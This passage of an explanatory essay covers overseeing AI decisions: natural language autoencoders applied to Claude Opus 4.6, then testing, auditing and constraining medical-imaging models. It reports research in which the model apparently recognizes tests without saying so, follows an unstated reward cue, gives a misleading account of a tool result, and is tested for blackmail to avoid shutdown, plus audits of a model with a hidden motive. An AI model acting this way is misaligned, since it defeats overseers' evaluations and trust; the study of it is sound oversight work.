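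Most of the information in the texts seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words, rather than in a private code that the two models could have developed. When the researchers paraphrased the texts, translated them into French or shuffled their bullet points, the reconstructions got only slightly worse. Editing the text can also change what the model does. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet about a starving rabbit, the verbalizer's text mentioned "rabbit" before the model had begun the second line. The researchers changed the rabbit words to mouse words, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's activations. About half the time, the model then ended the line on "mouse" or "house" instead.

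The verbalizer's texts can reveal things nobody was looking for. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The texts mentioned the language well before the model used it, as if the model had taken the user for a native speaker. This led researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. A probe probably couldn't have found this, because someone would first have had to think of the hypothesis.

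The texts also contain false statements. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a text that claimed the prompt contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" when it did not. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about general themes were more often true than specific details, and that true statements were more likely to recur in the texts for neighbouring tokens. Statements about the prompt are easy to check against the prompt, but nobody can check statements about the model's reasoning this way. The verbalizer is a full language model, so it may infer things that the activations do not contain, which a linear probe is much less able to do.

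Anthropic tested how useful the texts are by giving AI auditors a model with a deliberately hidden motive. Without access to the training data, the auditors identified the motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts with a natural language autoencoder and in less than 3 per cent with other tools. The autoencoder clearly helped, but most attempts still failed. Texts from autoencoders trained on a later layer mentioned some of the model's odd habits but not the motive behind them.

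### What a paragraph has to leave out

The verbalizer's text is less than 500 tokens. If each token is one of 100,000 possibilities, 500 tokens can carry at most about 8,300 bits, and readable prose carries far fewer. A vector of 4,096 activations at 16 bits each takes about 65,500 bits, so many different vectors must share the same text. The training does not ensure that the text leaves out only noise, so it may also leave out information that matters.

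The loss weights a feature by how much it contributes to the variance, which has little to do with whether it affects a decision. If a feature that determines whether the model refuses a request contributes 1 per cent of the variance, a text could omit it and still allow a reconstruction that recovers the other 99 per cent. The actual texts leave 20 to 40 per cent unrecovered, enough to omit 20 to 40 features of that size. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues add that a model may be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour trained into it.

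People may also prefer a summary that leaves out more detail. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) compares ordinary sparse autoencoder features, which describe one token at a time, with features of the average activations over a whole turn of a conversation. Using only a turn's features, an AI judge picked out that turn from ten candidates 95 per cent of the time with the token features and 74 per cent with the averaged ones. But when asked which set described the turn more completely, the judge chose the averaged features 77 per cent of the time. In one example, where the model had answered a number puzzle wrongly, the strongest token features concerned digits and arithmetic. The strongest averaged feature concerned incorrect answers to such puzzles, which an overseer would probably rather know about.

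Adding more text soon makes the explanations too long to read in full. Each explanation covers a single token at a single layer, so explaining every token of a 300-token answer could take 150,000 tokens. In practice, researchers read explanations only for selected tokens and may miss the tokens that matter.

### What a model's written reasoning omits

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is a short summary of a much larger computation, but the model also uses it as input while generating the rest of its response, so the text can help cause the answer as well as describe it. An overseer needs to know how often the text leaves out something that affected the answer.

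Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured one kind of omission, in which a model recognizes that it is being tested but does not say so in writing. For each of Opus 4.6's responses, they picked 50 tokens at random, generated a text for each token, and counted the response as "aware" if an AI grader found recognition of a test in any of the 50 texts. By this measure, the model recognized the test on 26 per cent of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, and in less than 1 per cent of ordinary conversations on Claude.ai. In a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding, such as deleting important files, the figure was 16 per cent, but the model never wrote that it might be in a test. Awareness exceeded 5 per cent on 10 of the 16 evaluations studied, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned it in writing.

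The percentages depend on the counting rule. If the 50 tokens were independent, a rate of 0.6 per cent per token would count 26 per cent of responses as aware. Some of the SWE-bench texts only named the benchmark's format, and a model could recognize a familiar format without behaving differently. The comparisons between conditions are more convincing than the absolute figures. When the researchers rewrote evaluation prompts to look more like real requests, measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11 evaluations they tried.

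To show that a factor the model didn't mention drove its answer, researchers have to change that factor. In a toy experiment, researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number. It always gave one until they added a line to the system prompt saying that even numbers would earn a reward. It then gave even numbers almost every time and never mentioned the reward, though its replies were usually bare numbers with no explanation. Small changes to the prompt altered the effect, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

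In a more natural case, the user asked Opus 4.6 to use a tool to work out a sum whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the disagreement, so the user got the right number but a false impression of where it came from. The verbalizer's texts suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand and relied on that, and an attribution graph supported this.

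Written reasoning can also contain information that the autoencoder misses. In a test of whether Opus 4.6 would blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the autoencoder detected suspicion of a test less often than the model expressed it in writing. The model's remark was a small part of a response several thousand tokens long, so a sample of 50 random tokens often missed it. Even the autoencoder's texts for tokens right next to the remark did not mention a test.

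## Testing decisions by outcomes and by altered inputs

An overseer can also judge a model by how its decisions turn out, without knowing how it reaches them. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilize mood for decades although its mechanism is still uncertain. The evidence for both was that patients got better. On this view, regulators should treat a scan-reading model like a drug and approve it for a specific use if it works for that use, however many features its decisions depend on.

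Plausible explanations have also led to harmful treatments in medicine. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed this was false. Many people expected high doses of vitamins to protect against disease, but in a trial of beta-carotene and retinol, people at high risk of lung cancer who took the supplements had more cancer and more deaths than those who did not.

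Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, set out this argument to answer it. They report a related criticism by Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), who think explanations can help describe how a model behaves in general but can't help a user judge a single case, because the user must rely on intuition to decide whether the explanation is sensible. Cinà and colleagues reply that testing and explanation are compatible. They think thorough testing should be the default, but an explanation can still reveal that a model is implausible before anyone pays for a trial. They also reject the comparison with drugs, giving the example of radiography machines, which only specialists may operate because users need to control the ways the machines can fail.

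Even according to the first reply, the tests are necessary with or without an explanation. The objection to the drug comparison seems stronger, because a pill contains the same molecule in every hospital, but a model's inputs change with the scanner, the staff and the patients.

Good results are also evidence only for the use that someone tested. In one case, a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients. This was accurate because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. The network would have passed a test on past records, but a hospital that used it to decide who needed intensive care would have given asthmatic patients low priority. Outcomes alone would have revealed this problem only if someone had tested the network in that role.

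### The Swedish mammography trial

The best example of such a test comes from breast-cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to screening with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, an AI system decided whether one or two radiologists would read each mammogram and helped them detect cancers.

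| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Interval cancers are those that screening misses and that are diagnosed before the next screening. Their rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant (95 per cent confidence interval: 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher). The trial's main purpose was to check that AI did not make screening much worse, and the researchers had decided in advance to accept an increase of up to 20 per cent in the interval cancer rate. The top of the confidence interval was just below that limit.

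The trial cannot yet show how many women benefited from the earlier diagnosis of cancers found with AI. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the group sizes as 53,043 and 52,872, so the rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The detection percentages imply about 338 and 262 cancers found at screening. Radiologists with AI found about 76 more cancers, but only about 11 fewer turned up later. Two random groups of this size should have had similar numbers of cancers, so some of the other 65 may be due to chance. Others may be slow-growing cancers that would have appeared after the follow-up period or never caused harm.

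Still, this is much better evidence about the AI system's value than any explanation of its scores could be, and collecting it didn't require knowing which features the system used. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, so the evidence applies to radiologists working with AI.

Few models will ever be tested this way. The trial enrolled women from April 2021 to December 2022, and these results were published in January 2026, by which time a developer could have replaced the software several times. Trafton reports that US regulators had approved 671 AI-enabled radiology devices by May 2024. Testing each one on 100,000 patients would require about 67 million patients.

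### How many tests it takes to rule out a rare failure

Even a large test provides little evidence about rare failures. Suppose a model fails on each case with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record 5 per cent of the time:

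$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Tests without a failure | Failure rate ruled out with 95% confidence | Failures still possible in a million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | Above 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | Above 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | Above 1 in 10,000 | 100 |

A single failure raises the number of tests needed for the last row from 30,000 to about 47,000. The standard is also hard for acceptable models to meet. A model that fails once in 20,000 cases has half the failure rate allowed in the last row, but only a 22 per cent chance of completing 30,000 tests without a failure.

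The formula assumes that the test cases are a random sample from the conditions of use, and that someone can tell whether each decision was right. In cancer screening, finding out can take two years. The bound also applies only to the average failure rate across everyone in the sample. If 2 per cent of patients belong to some group, 30,000 tests include about 600 of them, and finding no failures among them rules out only failure rates above 1 in 200 for that group.

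### Error rates by group and by hospital

A subgroup audit calculates error rates separately for different groups of patients. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021) did this for networks trained on three public X-ray collections totalling 707,626 images. The researchers measured how often the networks gave the label "no finding" to patients who were ill. In the Boston collection, the networks made this error more often for women, Black and Hispanic patients, patients under 20 and patients on Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes) than for other patients. The error was often even more common among patients in two of these groups. The same groups had fewer false alarms, so the networks were biased towards labelling them healthy rather than simply less accurate for them.

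An audit's result can depend on which error rate it uses. Suppose 100 of 1,000 young patients and 500 of 1,000 older patients are ill. A model clears 90 per cent of the healthy patients in both groups, but it also wrongly clears 30 per cent of the ill young patients and 20 per cent of the ill older ones. An ill young patient is more likely to be missed than an ill older one. But only 30 of the 840 young patients the model clears are ill (3.6 per cent), compared with 100 of the 550 older ones (18 per cent). The 2021 study found this kind of reversal for both age and sex. It used the share of ill patients who were wrongly cleared, because underdiagnosis can leave patients untreated.

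Another weakness is that software extracted the labels in these collections from radiologists' reports. If radiologists had missed disease more often in some groups, the audit would have counted those misses as correct. Small groups are also hard to audit. The study's categories for sex, age, race and insurance make 180 combinations, and 30,000 tests divided equally among them would leave 167 for each. Even with no failures in 167 tests, the true failure rate could be as high as 1.8 per cent.

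External validation tests a model on patients from hospitals whose data its developers did not use. *Artificial Intelligence in the Detection, Characterization, and Management of Renal Masses*, a review of kidney imaging, reports that performance often drops at a new hospital and that most studies use data from a single hospital. In one of its examples, a model did worse on MRI scans from other manufacturers' machines.

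A model's overall accuracy may carry over to a new hospital even when its fairness does not. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on the Boston X-rays, using six training methods, most of them designed to reduce unfairness or reliance on shortcuts. With ordinary training, the rate of missed disease differed by up to 30 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. The corrective methods could nearly close such gaps with little loss of AUC, at least on other patients from the same hospital.

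The researchers then tested the models on X-rays from elsewhere. Models with a higher AUC in Boston tended to have a higher AUC on the new images. The researchers also compared the models' fairness in Boston and elsewhere for 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient group. In five of these, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was positive but weak. A hospital that checked only a purchased model's overall accuracy could therefore miss a large gap between groups, even if the developer had honestly shown there was none. The researchers advise hospitals to test outside models on their own patients, according to Trafton.

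Yang and colleagues also found that the models that were fairest in new places were often those whose activations contained the least information about patients' demographics. An overseer choosing a model for a new hospital might therefore learn more from probing each model's activations for demographic information than from comparing the models' fairness figures at the old hospital.

### Changing one thing in an X-ray

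An audit can show that a model does worse for some patients without revealing what in their images causes the errors. Altering one feature of an image and rerunning the model can show whether that feature affects the output, however complicated the model's computation is.

*RoentMod* (2026) introduces a tool that makes such changes to chest X-rays. It compresses an image, adds random noise to the compressed version, and removes the noise in steps, guided by a written instruction such as "right upper lobe mass". The noise leaves enough of the original intact that the new image keeps most of the patient's anatomy. The tool combines an existing generator of synthetic X-rays with an existing method for editing ordinary pictures, and needed no further training.

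Two radiologists checked 800 edited images and judged 93 per cent of them realistic. The researchers had tried to add eight diseases or abnormalities. Six appeared in 89 to 99 per cent of the images meant to show them, and the researchers dropped the other two. They then took X-rays with no abnormality, added one of the six, and recorded how four existing models' predictions for all six changed.

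In all four models, adding one abnormality changed the predictions for others. Adding fluid in the lungs, for instance, changed the predicted probability of a hernia. Ark+ was the least affected, but adding a lung mass still moved patients up 20 to 58 percentile points in its rankings for every abnormality tested. The models seem to have learned partly to recognize sick people in general, which helps them predict because sick people often have several things wrong with them.

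Some of these changes may have been correct, because the edits did not always alter only the intended abnormality. Radiologists saw an enlarged heart in 35 to 50 per cent of the images meant to show most of the other abnormalities, and in 92 per cent of those meant to show fluid in the lungs. A model that predicted an enlarged heart for such an image would often be right, so the hernia result is more convincing than the results for enlarged hearts. The edits may also have introduced changes that networks can detect but radiologists cannot, as with race.

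The researchers also trained a new network on 65,315 real X-rays and 136,000 synthetic ones made by editing. The table compares the AUCs of this network and an existing one of the same type, trained only on real images from the same US collection. The Spanish images come from a hospital whose images were not used to train either network.

| Abnormality | US images, real only | US images, with synthetic | Spanish images, real only | Spanish images, with synthetic |
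|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Fluid around the lungs | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Pneumonia | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Hernia | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.90 |
| Lung mass | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

The gains were much smaller at the new hospital, except for hernias. Ark+, which had far more training data, still did better there on five of the six.

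Retraining removed most of the original shortcut but introduced a weaker one in the opposite direction. Each synthetic image was meant to show exactly one abnormality, so the network learned that one makes the others less likely and tended to underestimate them. The researchers found this by repeating the same test after retraining. But adding one abnormality at a time covers only six of the 63 possible combinations, so a model that goes wrong only when two particular abnormalities occur together could pass all six tests.

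Testing with altered inputs also requires deciding what to change. *SHORTKIT-ML* (2026) presents software that can help find candidates. It applies up to 20 automatic methods to a model's activations to look for traces of attributes such as sex or race, which the model may be using as shortcuts. When the researchers tested 12 of the methods on artificial data, three flagged a shortcut every time, even when there was none. Counting a shortcut only when at least seven methods flagged it eliminated the false alarms.

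That agreement is less impressive than it sounds, because only five of the 12 methods could tell whether the artificial data contained a shortcut. Four never reported one and three always did, so the rule in effect required four of the remaining five to report one. The rule missed weak shortcuts, which only five of the 12 methods reported, including the three that always report one. On real X-rays from Stanford, between three and five of the ten more reliable methods found traces of patients' sex. This is a reason to test whether sex affects the diagnosis, but it doesn't show that it does.

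### Leaving uncertain cases to a person

A model can be reliable on some cases and unreliable on others, and its overall record may not show this. If the model can distinguish between the two, it can decide the cases it handles reliably and leave the rest to a person.

Verboom and colleagues tested this arrangement on old mammograms from the Dutch screening programme. AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* gives the size of the dataset as 41,469 mammograms from 15,522 women, with 332 cancers found at screening and 34 found between screenings. For each mammogram, the AI system estimated the probability of cancer and how uncertain that estimate was. The best measure of uncertainty was the entropy of the average score for the most suspicious region. For a yes-or-no question with probability $p$, entropy is

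$$H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Entropy is highest, at 1 bit, when $p$ is 0.5, and falls to 0.14 bits when $p$ is 0.02 or 0.98. When the system was certain, it decided alone whether to clear the woman or recall her for more tests. Otherwise, two radiologists read the mammogram.

Healthcare in Europe reports that this arrangement would have found 6.6 cancers and recalled 23.7 women per 1,000 examinations, similar to the rates when two radiologists read every examination. Applied Radiology's *Hybrid AI-Radiologist Mammography Strategy Cuts Workload by 38% Without Sacrificing Accuracy* (2025) reports that it would have cut radiologists' workload by 38 per cent. The images dated from 2003 to 2018 and no patient's care depended on the system, so the study is much weaker evidence than the Swedish trial. One of the researchers said in a Radiological Society of North America press release that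 screening is not yet ready for AI to send women home without a radiologist looking at their mammograms.

Abstention also doesn't catch errors that a model makes with confidence, because entropy depends only on how close the score is to 0.5. A network that has learned to find collapsed lungs by looking for chest drains might give an untreated patient a score of 0.02, and the case would never reach a radiologist. To catch such errors, a hospital can have radiologists read a random sample of the confident cases too, though it would need a large sample to find rare ones.

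### What a good record can miss

A model's good record can become out of date. Suppose a new scanner raises a model's failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, and the hospital checks 100 random decisions a week. The hospital would wait ten weeks on average to see the first failure, and would need 30 weeks to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. During that time the model would also be failing more often in the decisions nobody checked.

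Tests also detect only the harms that someone has chosen to measure. The Swedish trial counted cancers and false alarms, but it did not measure whether radiologists who rely on AI for years become worse at reading mammograms without it. Cinà and colleagues mention this loss of skill as a risk of automation. Explanations might reveal some unexpected problems earlier, as the texts from a natural language autoencoder did when Claude Opus 4.6 answered English questions in other languages. But explanations of the AI's decisions would not have revealed a change in the radiologists.

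A more basic problem arises if a model recognizes tests and behaves differently in them. An X-ray network has no obvious way to do this, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs that Opus 4.6 recognized the test on 26 per cent of the problems in one coding benchmark. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognizes a test. If it passes 30,000 tests and recognizes 26 per cent of them, the other 22,200 still rule out failure rates above about 1 in 7,400 in real use. If it recognizes 99 per cent, only 300 tests are informative and the bound is 1 in 100. If it recognizes all of them, a clean record is no evidence of how it behaves in real use.

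The overseer cannot calculate the right bound without knowing how many tests the model recognized, and what the model writes may not reveal this. More realistic tests help. Checking a random sample of real decisions afterwards also helps, because the model then has no separate test to recognize. But that check finds a failure only after it has happened, which may be too late if the decision was to delete a company's files.

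## Restricting what a decision can depend on

Developers can limit in advance what a complex decision may depend on, instead of explaining or testing it. If a model never receives the hospital marker on an X-ray, it cannot use the marker, and nobody needs an explanation to know this. The four main ways to impose such limits are choosing a simple model, forcing the decision through named concepts, removing an unwanted signal, and training a network with very few internal connections.

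### Simple models by design

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that courts and hospitals should use models that need no separate explanation. An explanation that always agreed with a black box could replace it, so a simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. It may also cite features the model doesn't use. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal history. Race correlates with both, so a rule based on race might imitate the model's predictions fairly well, but it would be false to say that the model predicted an arrest because of someone's race.

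The claim that explanations must be wrong resembles Rao's complexity gap theorem and has the same weakness, because neither shows how often explanations are wrong. The point about features seems stronger because it applies even to an explanation that predicts every decision correctly.

Rudin's main example is CORELS, an algorithm that looks for the list of if-then rules with the lowest value of

$$\text{share of training cases misclassified}+\lambda\times\text{number of rules}$$

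With $\lambda=0.01$, CORELS keeps a rule only if it cuts the error by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, it produced three rules, which predict arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. The list is about as accurate as COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use. COMPAS needs more than 130 factors, and if clerks mistype 1 per cent of them, about 73 per cent of people will have at least one error in their score.

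However, COMPAS is secret rather than complicated. Experts designed it by hand, and Rudin thinks it would be interpretable if its owner published it. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) provide a better comparison with complex models in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*. They trained ten models to identify people who had had a heart attack, using survey answers from 442,067 Americans. One was an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate curve for each feature and some interactions between pairs. Its AUC was 0.843, and the best of the other nine reached 0.844.

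That model is transparent, but its explanations are too large for a person to grasp as a whole, because a prediction can involve 37 survey answers as well as the pairs. An analyst can still inspect and edit each curve separately.

Simple models sometimes perform worse than complex ones. On one of the seven tabular datasets in *XNNTab* (2025), a decision tree had a macro F1 score of 0.448, while XGBoost, a large ensemble of trees, scored 0.638. Macro F1 balances missed cases against false alarms, and a perfect model scores 1. Methods that explicitly optimize for sparsity also took significantly longer to train in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which compares 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets.

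Images are harder still. For example, Rudin's own group built a simplified version of Mirai, a network that predicts breast cancer risk from mammograms (Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues, 2024, *AsymMirai*). The simplified version, AsymMirai, relies on local differences between the left and right breasts. It had a lower AUC than Mirai for predicting cancer within one year (0.79 against 0.84) and within five years (0.66 against 0.71).

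### Decisions through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model splits a decision into two steps. To identify a bird, for example, one network scores an image for each concept on a list, such as "black wings" or "medium-sized". A second model then predicts the species from those scores alone. A user who notices a wrong score for "black wings" can correct it, and the second model will make a new prediction.

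The restriction fails if the scores carry more than the concepts they are named after, which is called *leakage*. Suppose a hospital's model has one concept, "enlarged heart", and must decide whether a patient has pneumonia. Half the patients have pneumonia, and half of those with and half of those without it have enlarged hearts, so the concept is useless for the decision. But the first network might learn to give these scores:

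| | Enlarged heart | Normal heart |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| No pneumonia | 0.85 | 0.05 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, every score correctly indicates whether the heart is enlarged. The second model can still diagnose pneumonia perfectly by answering "yes" when the score is 0.95 or 0.15 and "no" when it is 0.85 or 0.05. A doctor who reads "enlarged heart: 95 per cent" sees a correct statement about the heart and no sign that the exact score also encodes the pneumonia diagnosis.

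*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as the uncertainty about the label $y$ that the scores $\hat c$ remove beyond what the true concepts $c$ remove:

$$I(y;\hat c\mid c)=H(y\mid c)-H(y\mid \hat c,c)$$

Here $H$ is entropy. Knowing only whether the heart is enlarged leaves one bit of uncertainty about pneumonia. Also knowing the score removes that uncertainty, so the model leaks one bit.

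Trained networks also leak extra information through their concept scores. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) reports high accuracy on artificial data whose concepts contained no information about the label. Accuracy fell to about 0.5, the level of guessing, when the second model received yes-or-no values instead of scores. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example of a model that identifies men by encoding the name of a basketball team in its score for "young". Leakage is easy to miss because it does not lower accuracy.

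Yes-or-no values stop this kind of leak, but then the list of concepts has to contain everything the decision needs. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) describes models trained to identify bird species from 22 concepts, which are too few for the task. A model designed to prevent leakage was right 47.6 per cent of the time. Another, which could also use 500 unnamed activations, was right 73.3 per cent of the time and predicted the concepts almost as well.

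Espinosa Zarlenga argues that such leakage can be benign. Training penalized the leaky model for naming the wrong species when the researcher had set every concept to its true value, so the model still responded properly to corrections. It also gave weight to nearly the same concepts as the strict model, sharing on average 4.3 of the five strongest inputs for each species.

This is a good argument for letting users correct a model, but the 500 activations remove the limit on what a decision can depend on. In a hospital, they could encode the marker. Espinosa Zarlenga agrees that shortcuts are a legitimate concern but sees them as a problem for neural networks in general.

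Even without leakage, the bottleneck restricts only the second step. The first network can still use the hospital marker to decide whether the heart is enlarged. A low leakage score also does not prove that the second step is restricted. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), the design with the lowest score, close to zero, predicts the label from the image rather than from the concepts.

### Removing an unwanted signal

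Developers who know which signal they don't want can try to delete it. This is easiest when the signal has its own column in a table, but other columns may be correlated with it. At a single threshold, the explainable boosting machine detected 75 per cent of women's past heart attacks and 89 per cent of men's. The average gap over repeated runs was 12.8 points. When Bin Tareaf and colleagues deleted every term involving sex, a gap of 4.3 points remained, because other answers also differ between men and women. Adjusting the scores separately for each sex reduced the gap to 1.0 point, but this requires using the patient's sex.

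X-rays have no separate field for race that could be deleted. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen tried three ways of altering X-rays before training a network to diagnose disease. Masking blacks out everything beyond a margin around the lungs, cropping trims the image to a rectangle containing the lungs, and CLAHE evens out contrast within small tiles. They then froze each trained network and trained a probe to predict race from its activations. They tested the networks on images from the Boston collection used for training and on 51,627 images from Stanford.

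| Preprocessing | Race AUC, Boston | Race AUC, Stanford | Diagnosis AUC, Boston | Diagnosis AUC, Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 |
| Masking | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 |
| Cropping | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 |
| CLAHE | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.765 | 0.738 |

Sutariya and Petersen recommend cropping, which lowered the race AUC at Stanford with almost no loss in diagnostic performance. But cropping reduced the probe's advantage over guessing by only about a quarter there, and not at all in Boston. Masking removed nearly half of the probe's advantage at Stanford, but also about a fifth of the diagnostic network's advantage over guessing. Average differences in diagnostic AUC between racial groups hardly changed. With cropping, they fell from 0.078 to 0.068 at Stanford and rose from 0.033 to 0.035 in Boston.

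Even on the unaltered images, the probe predicted race with an AUC of only 0.64, far below the 0.98 that Gichoya and colleagues reached. Their networks were trained to predict race, while this probe could use only the information that a diagnostic network retained. The low AUCs therefore do not show that the altered images no longer contain information about race.

A signal spread across the whole image is hard to remove because it occupies the same pixels as the signs of disease. Cropping still leaves the lungs, and the patch experiments showed that a ninth of an X-ray can be enough for a model to recognize race fairly well. Evening out the contrast changes the grey levels but leaves shapes and textures. A filter that removed every trace of the signal would have to change the whole image, including the parts needed for a diagnosis.

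Developers can also remove information about a patient's group from the model's activations. In the earlier example of a signal that shifts 4,000 activations slightly, deleting 90 per cent of them would still leave an AUC of 0.76 for identifying the group. Subtracting the one direction along which the groups differ works much better, because in that example it removes the signal completely and keeps the other 3,999 dimensions. But if the directions for race and disease have a cosine similarity of 0.6, subtracting the direction for race also removes some evidence of disease, and a diagnostic AUC of 0.90 falls to about 0.85. Subtraction also misses signals that depend on how activations combine. For example, two activations can have the same sign in one group and opposite signs in the other, while each averages zero in both groups. There is then no average difference to subtract, but a later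 layer could still distinguish the groups by comparing the two activations.

Another approach is to stop a network from learning features for the unwanted signal. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020), using training data in which patients with heart failure tended to be older. They trained a network to detect pneumonia on data without this skew, then froze everything except the last layer, which they trained on the skewed heart failure data. On test patients for whom age did not predict the diagnosis, the AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.66 for ordinary training. The 95 per cent confidence intervals were wide (0.73 to 0.92 and 0.54 to 0.77). The method requires a related task with unskewed data, and features learned for pneumonia may still reveal age.

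### Networks with few connections

The methods so far limit the information a decision can use. Developers can also limit how a network combines it. In an ordinary network, almost every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, and each connection has a weight, a number that sets its strength. In *weight-sparse* training, most weights are zero, so each unit has only a few connections.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models this way at OpenAI, using Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, keeping fewer and fewer as training went on, until about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. For each of 20 simple tasks, they then looked for the *circuit*, the smallest set of units that could still do the task when every other unit was fixed at its average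 value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and nine connections. One unit detects an opening quotation mark, another records whether it is single or double, and a later layer copies that type to the end of the string.

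Another circuit averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text to determine whether to close a list with one bracket or two. Gao and colleagues reasoned that a very long list would dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with a single bracket, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. The explanation predicted a failure that nobody had seen, which is strong evidence for it.

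Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and to run as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues think weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They also could not keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, still lists this as a challenge.

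Small circuits can also be misleading. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. Drori then searched for a circuit that performed a nonsense task, predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, and about 30 nodes were enough for more than 95 per cent accuracy. In another test, the full model chose correctly between "him" and "her" 81 per cent of the time on a kind of sentence not used in the search, while many of the extracted circuits were almost always wrong. Drori blames the search method, not sparse training. Drori also set the unused units to zero instead of their averages, which makes small circuits easier to find.

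Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, avoided the search by examining single weights. They asked a language model to describe when each weight mattered, then tested the description on new text. They found reliable short descriptions for 15 and 10 per cent of the non-zero weights in two sparse models, and for 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two ordinary ones. Sparse training helps a good deal, but most of the non-zero weights in the sparse models still have no such description.

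Other researchers have looked for kinds of sparsity that take less computation. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) limits the number of active neurons instead of the number of weights, allowing 8 of 8,192 in each of five layers. A median of 12 neurons was enough to reproduce a prediction, though the model had learned only from short children's stories. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates a trained model's weight matrices as products of two sparse ones. In a model with 27 billion parameters, replacing a single matrix this way gave smaller circuits than rival methods. All the matrices were replaced only in GPT-2 Small, a much smaller model from 2019.

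Deleting weights from a finished model doesn't seem to help. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70 or 90 per cent of the weights from an image network. Before the removal, the circuit for recognizing one kind of object took up about 11,000 of the network's 74,160 nodes, and afterwards it was slightly larger.

### When the restricted signal was the source of the accuracy

A restriction that lowers accuracy may have removed a shortcut or real evidence. In the heart-attack survey, all ten models had an AUC of about 0.89. When Bin Tareaf and colleagues removed two features, an earlier diagnosis of heart disease and a chest scan, each model's AUC fell by about 0.05. The lost accuracy was not worth keeping, since these features would be little help in finding people whose disease nobody has noticed. Doctors often make that diagnosis or order that scan because of a heart attack.

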